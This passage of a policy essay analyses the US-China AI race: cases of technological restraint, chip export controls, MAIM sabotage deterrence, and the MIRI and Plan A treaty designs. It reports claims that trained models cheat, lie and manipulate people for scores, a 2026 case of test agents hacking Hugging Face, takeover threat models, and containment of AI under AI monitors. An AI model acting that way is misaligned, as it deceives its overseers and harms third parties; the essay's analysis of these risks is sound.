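The history is less helpful if a superintelligence can do much of the work that Ding's countries had to do themselves, such as training engineers and persuading thousands of firms to reorganize. A cyberweapon doesn't have to spread through the economy. Ding's argument is therefore stronger against racing for prosperity than against Aschenbrenner, who expects AI to start improving itself and turn a short lead into military dominance. An essay from the Lowy Institute questions whether a short lead would have that effect, because Chinese developers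 would probably follow closely and America couldn't keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. But that monopoly lasted four years, which is a long time if AI compresses decades of progress into a few years.

The US and China would still be rivals even if Ding is right. David Sacks defines winning as a world that runs on American technology instead of China's, which makes the race a contest over adoption. That contest is probably safer, since a country can win customers without building anything that might escape its control.

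### Technologies people have held back

Profit does not always determine how technology develops. Grace lists about ten valuable technologies that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear power, genetically modified food and human cloning. Three cases from biology show how such restraint works and how hard it was to resist the temptation to cheat.

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They feared the experiments could create dangerous microbes. Researchers largely complied, and in February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, to replace the moratorium with rules. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria, and scientists would not do the most dangerous ones. The US National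 Institutes of Health turned these principles into guidelines in 1976 and could withdraw funding from anyone who broke them.

Individual scientists had a fairly strong incentive to cheat, because prizes and patents go to whoever is first. In 1977 a team at the University of California, racing to copy the insulin gene, used a piece of carrier DNA before the authorities had approved it. But scientists never had to resist the temptation for long. The full moratorium lasted about seven months, after which most of the work resumed. Officials relaxed the rules from 1979 as experiments turned out safer than people had feared.

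Human cloning has been off limits for longer. After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, dozens of countries banned the cloning of people. The United States never passed a federal ban, yet no human clone has been confirmed anywhere. Public revulsion and the medical danger explain most of this restraint. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs, and few parents or doctors would accept such odds. Countries also have very little incentive to defect, since a cloned baby gives them no advantage over their neighbors.

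Germline editing, which changes genes that a child will pass on, offers a country somewhat more. It might produce healthier or more capable citizens, but only after decades, and parents can already avoid many inherited diseases by screening embryos. The main breach of the norm against it came in November 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited twin girls as embryos. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. It is encouraging that China enforced the norm against its own scientist without a treaty requiring it to, but the authorities acted only after he had announced the result himself. Punishing someone afterwards can protect a norm against gene editing, but it would not stop an AI system that had already escaped control.

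None of these cases combined a huge prize with a rival who could seize it quickly. Nuclear power, also on Grace's list, comes closer in economic value, and restraint there was patchy. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while China is building more than any other country. The biology cases show that people sometimes hold back a useful technology, but they are weak evidence about whether two great powers would hold back one they thought could decide a war.

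### Racing against a rival who isn't

Haydn Belfield's essay *Are you really in a race?* (2022) describes two well-informed men who helped speed up a race because they were wrong about the other side.

German chemists discovered fission in December 1938, and in August 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard drafted the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The United States then began building its own. By the middle of 1942, German officials had decided against an all-out effort, but the Americans didn't know this. In late 1944 they captured papers in Strasbourg which showed that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project on grounds of conscience once the German threat had gone. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany's surrender.

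Szilard's fear was reasonable in 1939, when a Nazi bomb would have been a disaster and nobody could rule one out. Continuing to work on the bomb at full speed after that threat had gone is much harder to defend, though by then the war with Japan supplied another reason. Szilard had also persuaded American physicists to stop publishing on fission, which Grace counts as an example of restraint. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the papers had stopped, guessed why, and urged Stalin to build a bomb. Chinese readers could draw a similar conclusion when American AI companies stop publishing their methods.

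Belfield's other case is Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans at the RAND Corporation and believed in the "missile gap". In 1957 the US Air Force predicted that the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960, several hundred more than the United States planned to deploy. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. In September 1961, satellite photographs helped American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. Ellsberg later put the true number of missiles at four, at a time when the United States had about forty.

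The correction didn't stop the buildup. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union expanded its own force and by 1970 had more intercontinental missiles than the Americans. A race that had been largely imaginary in 1960 had become real, though the Soviets had other reasons to build, including their humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis.

According to Minval Politika, the Air Force based its missile gap forecast on what Soviet factories could produce. Qian finds similar reasoning in Washington today, where people mistake China's resources for capabilities and its ambitions for achievements, citing, for example, its many science graduates and returning researchers. Yet of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. The comparison with the missile gap is limited, however, because testers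 can measure released Chinese models directly, and those models are only six to eight months behind. Americans today are more likely to misjudge what China intends than what it can build.

### When both sides already believe it

A race can be real even if it began with a mistake. At a conference on US-China relations broadcast by the Sinica Podcast, one speaker said "rivalry" was the right word because both sides believe it is. Contributors to a Cambridge anthology on the AI arms race, described in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, similarly warn that the race story is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can be self-fulfilling.

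This is a problem for anyone who hopes to end the race by showing that the story is false. In a trust dilemma, a country that expects its rival to race does best to race too, even if both have bad reasons for expecting the other to race. Grace accepts this. She doesn't recommend doing nothing when you know the other side is racing by mistake, but she suggests talking to it as well. So the two countries together may be able to choose not to race, even if neither has much choice alone.

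Grace adds that if the United States would slow down were it not for China, as the usual excuse goes, then China could propose that both slow down, and the United States would accept. An American president who refused would show that fear of China had never been the only reason for racing.

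## The case for keeping a lead or deterring the rival

Some people who fear losing control of AI doubt that either government would keep its word, so they would not rely on an offer like that. Instead of an agreement, they have suggested that the United States stay far enough ahead of China to pause for safety work when it needs to, or that each country threaten to disable any project that seems about to give the other a decisive advantage.

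### Spending a lead on safety

The argument for keeping a lead starts from the risk that an authoritarian country could win the race. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which opposes the race, reports that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have both said a more democratic world depends on democratic countries developing AGI before authoritarian ones do. An authoritarian government with a decisive advantage might abolish free elections everywhere and stay in power for good.

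A lead also gives the leader time to be careful. With a seven-month lead, American developers could stop for up to seven months without falling behind. Aschenbrenner would save a six-month delay for the middle of an intelligence explosion.

A simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use, shows why the ability to stop matters. A developer's safety range is the most capable AI it can build and use safely, and its frontier is the most capable AI it has built so far. The danger comes when the frontier passes the safety range. To prevent this, a developer needs tests that show when it is getting close, and it must be able to stop, because the tests are of little use if it would carry on whatever the results.

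But the United States may find it hard to use its lead to pause development. The seven-month lead is the country's as a whole, so no single company can use it. If Anthropic stopped for six months, another American company would probably pass it well before the end. Washington would have to make all the American companies stop together, and Speaker Johnson opposes that kind of moratorium.

A rival can also erase a lead by stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who has the weights has the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which AI companies reach level two or three and would need level five to keep out the most capable states. They doubt that a few months' work would close that gap. A government may also never think its lead is large enough to give any of it up, since nobody Qian asked in Washington could say how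 large a lead would be enough.

### What chip controls can buy

Export controls on chips are the main way to lengthen the lead. America's greatest advantage is in compute, and only a few companies can make the best chips, so Washington can restrict chips much more easily than ideas.

A rough calculation suggests that controls add months rather than years to a lead. The world's stock of AI compute grows about 3.3-fold a year. Better methods have also halved the compute needed for a given result roughly every eight months, which is equivalent to a further 2.8-fold increase in compute a year. If both trends hold, developers' effective compute grows about ninefold a year. If nothing else about Chinese development changed, halving China's compute would set it back by the time effective compute takes to double, which is log 2 / log 9.3 ≈ 0.31 years, or just under four months. That estimate roughly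 fits the nine-month gap projected in Tom's Hardware.

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. By the fall of 2026, exporters needed a license to send such chips to about 40 countries, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). They also needed one to send the chips anywhere in the world to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China.

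This left Chinese companies free to rent computing power from foreign owners. In January 2025 the chip analyst Dylan Patel said on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, was a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud businesses. He also said that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data centers over a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of this was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

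On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department announced a rule against such renting, and it took effect three days later. Exporters now need a license if they know that chips are going to a data center anywhere in the world that will give a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 Nvidia H100s. The limit is low, roughly a thousandth of what smugglers may have brought into China through 2025.

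The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit applies to linked data centers taken together and covers access through intermediaries. Chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if their owner starts renting them to Chinese companies. Operators that already do so have 90 days to get a license. Exporters now need licenses for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates. The rule also repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a broader worldwide licensing system that the government never enforced.

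Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the new rule does not ban American chips from foreign data centers. Officials will decide on applications case by case, so the rule's effect depends on how many they approve. American policy on chip exports has varied. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a more powerful relative of the H100, to approved customers in China.

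### Whether controls slow China or spur it

Chinese developers' complaints are some of the best evidence that export controls slow them down. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. China's small share of the world's compute, even with smuggling, is further evidence.

Critics reply that controls make Chinese developers more efficient and give Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Nvidia said that the AI Diffusion Rule risked "squandering America's hard-won technological advantage", as Semafor reported in *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling chips, but the worry is reasonable. In 2024 China set up its largest chip investment fund so far, worth 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). But it started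 its first such fund in 2014, eight years before the controls, so it already wanted its own chips.

Both sides of the debate over export controls could be right, because the controls might slow Chinese AI now and strengthen Chinese chipmaking later. That trade-off would be worthwhile to someone who expects superintelligence within five years, but not to someone who expects it in twenty-five. The controls haven't visibly widened the gap between the two countries' models since 2023, but nobody knows whether the gap would have closed without them.

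### Mutual assured AI malfunction

A country could deter a rival without staying ahead of it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that any great power would try to stop a rival from building superintelligence. The rival could use it to dominate everyone else, or could lose control of it and put everyone in danger, so other countries would have a strong reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded. If every government expected sabotage, none would think a bid for dominance was worth starting. The three call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

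The threats would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centers, so that a country could back down at each step. The name MAIM (mutual assured AI malfunction) recalls mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack because they expect retaliation, but MAIM means stopping a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say this difference makes some objections irrelevant. In the game-theoretic model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for instance, deterrence fails because the loser of the race can't strike back, but MAIM doesn't require the loser to do so.

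Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) requires a line that governments can recognize, a way to detect when a rival crosses it, the ability to stop the rival's project, and a threat that the rival believes.

Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out all the research needed to build their successors. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that favors halting frontier AI development, objects that a country could reach that point in small steps, none of which would justify an attack, and that the last step might leave too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts put months or years between a recursion and superintelligence. They also argue that a threat can work without an exact line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack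 with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem reluctant to test how destructive it would have to be.

The objection about small steps looks stronger now than in 2025, because Anthropic and several Chinese companies are working on recursive self-improvement. If companies are already moving toward it gradually, a government will struggle to say which month's progress is worth fighting over.

Large data centers are easy to see, but it's much harder to tell what is running in them. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that developers might hide their data centers or spread the work over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja think spies can learn a great deal because security at most AI companies is lax. They also say the threat of sabotage would give governments leverage to demand inspections. MIRI finds this circular because a government can't credibly threaten to respond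 to activity it can't see, and under this plan it would need to make the threat before it could see the activity.

Sabotage may also achieve little. MIRI expects it to delay projects rather than stop them, since developers can restore their work from a saved copy and rebuild what they lose. In the war games MIRI describes, the United States and China repeatedly sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept making progress, but more slowly.

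### Why the threat may not deter

RAND's Iskander Rehman and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a country threatened with an attack on its AI program may as well defy the threat and hope no attack comes, because it would lose the program whether it gave in or was attacked.

The formula for cheating on a treaty applies here too. Let *s* be the chance that sabotage succeeds, *G* what a country gains if its project survives, and *L* what it loses, beyond the project itself, if the project doesn't survive. A country gains on average by racing when *s* < *G*/(*G* + *L*). If *L* is zero, only sabotage that is certain to succeed can deter it. If sabotage has an 80% chance of success, the threatening country must also impose a further loss worth a quarter of *G*. If the gain is world dominance, that probably means attacking much more than data centers.

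Such an attack might start a war, and a government that fears this may not carry out its threat. Wildeford and Delaney note that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States publicly commit to responding to attacks on its AI infrastructure, for example with sanctions, and calls the lack of such a policy a significant gap. Such a commitment would also be a form of deterrence, but it would discourage the sabotage on which MAIM depends.

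Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can still be useful if a country races anyway, because it has to spend money on protection instead of research and may choose less dangerous methods. They also believe that a race to superintelligence would tempt countries to attack one another even if nobody had proposed MAIM, so it is better to agree on the signals beforehand. This second reply is reasonable but incomplete, because a doctrine that treats strikes on data centers as normal could also make them more likely, and nobody has shown whether that risk would be larger than the benefit of agreed signals.

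MIRI suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the gathering of many chips in one place. Both are easier to detect and would leave more time to respond. A government that enforced such a line would prevent frontier AI development altogether, which is close to imposing a pause by threat.

### Whether the winner would really win

Both strategies assume that superintelligence could bring a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt this. If AI improves through many levels, a country at level 30 might overwhelm one at level 15 but not one at level 29, so the winner would need a large lead. Followers can prevent that by copying or stealing the leader's technology or sabotaging its work. An intelligence explosion might create a large enough lead, but fast development with little human oversight is also the most likely way to lose control of AI,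 in which case no country would have the advantage.

They also argue that racing raises the total risk. They list five dangers:

1. AI systems with the wrong aims take over.
2. A small group uses obedient AI to seize power.
3. A country goes to war to stop its rival from getting AGI.
4. Rapid disruptions add up until society breaks down.
5. People gradually hand over control because their competitors do.

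Technical work on making AI follow its developers' intentions directly addresses only the first. The others need laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to create, and a race leaves less time to create them. A race also hurts the technical work, because if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaces it.

They put the argument into a series of payoff tables, in which the numbers serve only to rank the outcomes for each country.

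| Stage of the argument | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Only its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Add the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubt the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Add the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma. With the final payoffs, a country does better to hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too.

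Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument depends mostly on its last step, which adds the gains from cooperation. Before that, they lower the value of racing alone to 3 and say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But racing is still never worse than holding back, and it's better if the rival races, so a country with any doubt about its rival would still race. People who distrust agreements don't expect to get the gains from cooperation that would change this. However, 3 may be too high a value for racing alone, since a country can lose control of its AI even without a rival. If that danger lowered the value to 2, the game would be a trust dilemma even without gains from cooperation.

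Their argument is strongest against a country that would cut safety work to win, and weaker against one that plans to stop and be careful once it is far ahead. But even that country has to hurry until then, and its rival can see it hurrying without knowing whether it will stop. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that the United States might lose the race. They also worry that AI makes the balance of power hard to judge, so two countries could go to war, each expecting to win.

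Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are undecided about MAIM. They think it might give researchers more time to work on safety, but only for a while, because better chips and methods will eventually let developers do without huge data centers. They can't tell whether deterrence or an open race is more likely to lead to nuclear war.

### What a lead does to a later agreement

A lead can make it easier for the United States to sign. If a Chinese developer broke a pause, it would first have to make up seven months, which would give Americans longer to notice and respond. China would have no such margin. If the Americans cheated they would pull further ahead at once, and if everyone kept the agreement China would stay in second place. (In some formal models, a clear lead can undo a mutual pause that equals would have kept.)

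Export controls are negotiable, so the United States could offer to loosen them in an agreement with China. In November 2025, after trade talks with China, the Commerce Department suspended for a year a rule that extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones, according to Swanson's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025). But if Washington trades a control away, it gives up the lead that the control protects. Keeping the controls, however, feeds Chinese experts' suspicion that Americans want to contain China.

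The leader would therefore need to convince its rival that it won't abuse its position. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study how the United States could promise not to threaten other countries' survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so. A public promise works when breaking it would hurt the country that made it, but a dominant country might have little to fear from anyone it had deceived. Its leaders may also change, or may want more once they have more power. Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that American promises would not reassure Russia, for example.

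Patell and Guest are somewhat more hopeful. China may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one to destroy China's independence. Given such doubts, a partly believable promise might be enough to prevent a war. Reassuring Beijing would be harder once the advantage was certain and only weeks away. An American government that plans to use its lead to work on safety therefore has good reason to say so early, and to offer terms while China still has doubts.

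## The case for a US-China agreement, and two designs for one

People who favor an agreement between the United States and China think AI that escaped human control would harm the country that built it as much as the other. So each government should prefer both holding back to both racing. If each can also check well enough that the other is holding back, instead of relying on reassurances, they have good reason to make a deal.

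Two groups have worked out in detail what the deal might contain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), from MIRI's governance team, contains a draft treaty to halt the development of superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and five co-authors, describes Plan A, under which the two countries would develop superintelligence slowly and in full view of each other.

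### Winning does not protect the winner

In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at CAISI, argues that training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalize the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Christiano thinks the attack unfolded much as a takeover would, except that the agents weren't trying to take over and didn't treat people as obstacles.

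Most experts are less worried than that. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

Whatever the right number is, it applies to the winner too. The winning country gets the system first, so the system can go wrong there first. A seven-month lead would not protect it from software that can copy itself across the world's networks.

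An essay from the Lowy Institute treats the shared danger as a reason to race. Everyone shares the risk of extinction but only the winner gets the prize, so a country should accept the risk and try to win. That makes sense for a country that is certain its rival will race, because holding back would give up the prize and leave the danger in place. But two countries deciding together have a better option, since they can avoid most of the danger by both stopping.

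But a country might prefer a race to mutual restraint if it expected to win and thought the danger was small, so this part of the argument is weaker for the United States than for China. People who don't fear a takeover can also want restraint. Scher and colleagues point out that a halt would reduce the risks of war, mass unemployment and extreme concentration of power.

A government that expects to share in a catastrophe has some reason not to cheat on an agreement, according to RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, which uses a game-theoretic model. But a government that cheats to reach AGI first will stop only if others can detect it. Detection looks possible in principle, because frontier AI needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips. RAND adds that a government can't prove its AI companies are complying if it can't see what they are doing, so each country needs good oversight of its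 own companies before it can make a credible promise to other countries.

### Why two countries might be enough to begin

A pause by both countries would gain more time than an American pause alone. Scher and colleagues think that even if nobody enforced the pause in other countries, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. That might be long enough to bring everyone else into the pause, though not to make superintelligence safe.

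The two countries would have a lot of leverage over other countries. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) notes that the few companies and factories that can design and make advanced AI chips are all in the United States, China or places that depend heavily on one of them. Countries that joined could get access to AI infrastructure and a share of the benefits, while those that refused might face sanctions.

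Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and others have their own interests and leverage, and would bargain hard. That is probably right, though few of them have frontier AI companies to restrain, so they would mostly bargain over compensation.

Taiwan is the most awkward case, because its factories make most of the world's AI chips and China claims the island as its own. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan isn't a party to the treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities.

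### Why China might accept a tie

China is behind, so a deal that held both countries level would improve its position. Alexander, who did some of the writing for Plan A, gives this as a reason to expect China to agree, along with the fears of disruption and loss of control that it shares with the United States.

In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the blogger 1a3orn doubts that China will see itself as losing. China leads the United States in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else, and a confident, rising power may not believe that an eight-month lag in AI will be its downfall. Kokotajlo replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal, because the side falling behind is usually more eager for one.

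But both governments would have to accept the same agreement. Friedman argues that Plan A attracts China by offering access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. He adds that Chinese leaders might fully understand the danger and still prefer a weaker AI industry of their own to a stronger one that foreigners inspect.

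So the prospect of a tie could persuade the country that is behind to join an agreement, but not the one that is ahead. The leader, currently the United States, would join only if it feared losing control of AI more than it valued its lead.

### The MIRI draft

The MIRI draft would forbid anyone to train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site at the data center. The developer would also have to hand over its code for review, give the inspectors access to its training data, and use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller training runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models, but they couldn't train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

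These limits are low. DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and better methods will produce more capable models with the same compute. The agreement's technical staff could allow larger training runs for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

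Governments would also have to find and register every group of connected chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would have 120 days to do this and would update the register every 90 days. Owners would need approval to move chips, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors confirmed its destruction.

The number 16 comes from the training limits. At half their top speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A group of chips small enough to avoid registration would therefore be too slow to train a large model.

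The draft's most controversial part is a ban on research that would make general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but see no way around it, because better methods would soon undermine the limits on compute. If the compute needed for the same performance keeps falling threefold each year, as the draft assumes, developers could match R1 within the 10²⁴ limit after about 15 months. A single discovery can also save years. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold. Governments would enforce the ban partly by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. Enforcement is easier because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

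Countries that didn't join would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. If one of them tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project. This threat of sabotage resembles MAIM's, but members would be enforcing a rule they had accepted themselves.

The halt has no end date and might last decades. It would continue until researchers had spent years successfully solving problems in alignment (making AI systems reliably aim at what people want) and broadly agreed that their methods would work on a superintelligence. The governments might also insist on protections against misuse and on a single, globally monitored project to build the technology.

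Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposed agreement, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, everyone would forgo useful AI, and governments could abuse their new powers over chips and researchers. They also say the political will for it did not yet exist as of mid-2025, because neither government was worried enough. They suggest building up to it in stages, starting with steps that increase transparency and trust. The AI dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 could be one such step, although War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that it has no means of verification or enforcement.

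### Plan A

The AI Futures Project calls its scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. It puts the arrival of superintelligence in 2030 without a deal and 2040 with one.

ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* describes a scenario in which the US and Chinese governments pause the development of new models in 2029, while people keep using the old ones. By 2030 most other countries have joined them in a consortium. The two governments jointly control the supply of new chips, track down nearly all the old chips, and move those into data centers that both sides can inspect.

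Companies then resume training, under a limit on how capable their models may be. Both countries raise the limit at the same time and rate. All AI research is public, so dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and everyone can use the resulting AI.

In the mid-2030s the governments stop raising the limit on AI capability, leaving it at about the level of the most gifted people. AI systems at that level might not have quite the right aims, but Plan A argues that people could still contain them in heavily guarded data centers, with other AI systems watching everything they did. It doesn't expect this to work for a superintelligence. Vast numbers of the contained systems then spend several years working on alignment. Around 2040, once people are confident in the results, they give AI the final say over things like nuclear weapons, so that nobody can start a war or stage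 a coup. They then move to superintelligence. Alexander says the 2040 date is partly for the sake of the story, and that people should wait until 2100 if the AI systems say they need that long to be sure.

Under this design, called mutually assured compute destruction, each country would leave its AI infrastructure open to destruction by the other to discourage cheating. The United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working unless the other country kept sending them encrypted permission to continue. If one country caught the other cheating, it could shut down or bomb the other's data centers, and the other could do the same in return.

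| | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| **Aim** | Prevent superintelligence until people can build it safely | Reach superintelligence slowly, with many companies and countries taking part |
| **Limits** | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and no research toward superintelligence | A shared ceiling on capability, which rises until the mid-2030s |
| **Duration** | No fixed end, possibly decades | About 11 years, from 2029 to 2040 |
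| **Exit** | After years of success in alignment research and broad agreement that the methods work | After AI systems have helped solve alignment and people have confirmed that the result is safe |

The main disagreement is about how to use the time a deal would provide. Plan A expects any deal to fall apart eventually, because secret projects would continue to make progress and more efficient methods would one day let people train dangerous AI on a few hidden machines. It therefore proposes using the time quickly, by having AI do the safety research. Scher and colleagues call that an irresponsible gamble, because AI good enough to solve alignment may already be too dangerous to trust with it.

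The two plans also treat research in opposite ways. Plan A would have all research published, which would make progress harder to hide but give anyone who cheats the latest methods. The MIRI draft would slow the development of new methods, but someone would have to police what scientists think about. Plan A doesn't rule out a longer halt, and one co-author wrote in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's launch post that such a halt might even be better than the plan.

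### A joint laboratory

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib have proposed that the two countries develop advanced AI together in a joint laboratory. Neither would then need to fear that the other would get it first. But each would still have to check that the other had no secret project at home, which might use what its scientists had learned in the laboratory. And the laboratory would make AI safer only if it worked more carefully than today's companies do.

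### Who settles disputes

The AI Futures Project imagines a dispute in 2031, when a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning after its release. Chinese regulators think it's fine, but American ones want to ban it. The American president phones Xi Jinping, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi finally agrees to a ban that covers both countries.

1a3orn finds this alarming. International agreements normally give countries a procedure for settling disagreements, as the World Trade Organization does for trade, but Plan A seems to offer nothing between shouting and destroying a large part of each other's economy. Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal, but that even muddling through case by case would improve on what we have now. That may be true, but the reply doesn't address 1a3orn's other argument,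 that leaders would hesitate to sign such a deal.

The MIRI draft does have a procedure for changing its limits. A council, initially just the United States and China, decides by consensus, so nothing changes if the two disagree. This works well for proposals to relax a limit, because either country can refuse, but less well when better methods mean a limit needs tightening. In an emergency, the head of the technical staff can tighten a limit immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, so either country could prevent it from lasting.

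### Dry tinder

Under Plan A, companies hold back software improvements from about 2030 but keep building data centers. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood.

Under the deal, the world's AI compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would therefore be 5 × 5 = 25 times faster than without the plan, so one that would have taken a year could be over in two weeks. If the deal collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times faster and could be over in less than a day. Cheats could also start using every technique that the consortium had published but banned.

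How much this matters depends on how dangerous the race would have been without a deal. If an intelligence explosion is already almost certain to kill everyone, making it faster changes little. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented one, Plan A could create a danger that didn't exist before. The MIRI draft has a milder version of the same problem, because it leaves existing chips in use and concedes that a country which broke the agreement might be able to move quickly.

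Forethought leans toward the reverse of Plan A, freezing the construction of data centers and chip factories while letting software improve slowly. Countries could always build more data centers later, but they would be very reluctant to demolish existing ones. One reader replied that this would be worse, because software progress is less predictable and harder to govern. Forethought grants that software leaks more easily to secret projects, and that today's larger models may be safer than smaller ones that reason in ways people can't read. The argument about keeping options open is also incomplete, because nobody can take back a discovery once others know about it.

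### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

Plan A tries to deter cheating by threatening to destroy the cheating country's data centers. Forethought doubts that a country could detect cheating and respond within days, but its main worry is that the country would choose not to respond. Fear of retaliation keeps nuclear powers from attacking each other. Under Plan A, the same fear would discourage a country from punishing its rival for cheating, even though the plan depends on its willingness to do so.

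Punishment would also do enormous economic damage. A country that cheated could rebuild unless its rival also destroyed its chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. China might even lose ground by punishing the United States. Both countries would keep some chips in storage, out of the other's reach, in proportion to what they owned before the deal, so after mutual destruction China's compute would fall from about half of America's to a tenth.

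According to Forethought, one possible fix is to program AI systems to bomb the data centers automatically when they detect a violation. That would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could wreck both economies before anyone could step in. Letting AI make that decision also conflicts with the reason people signed the deal, which was their fear of losing control of AI.

### Whether it invites a first strike

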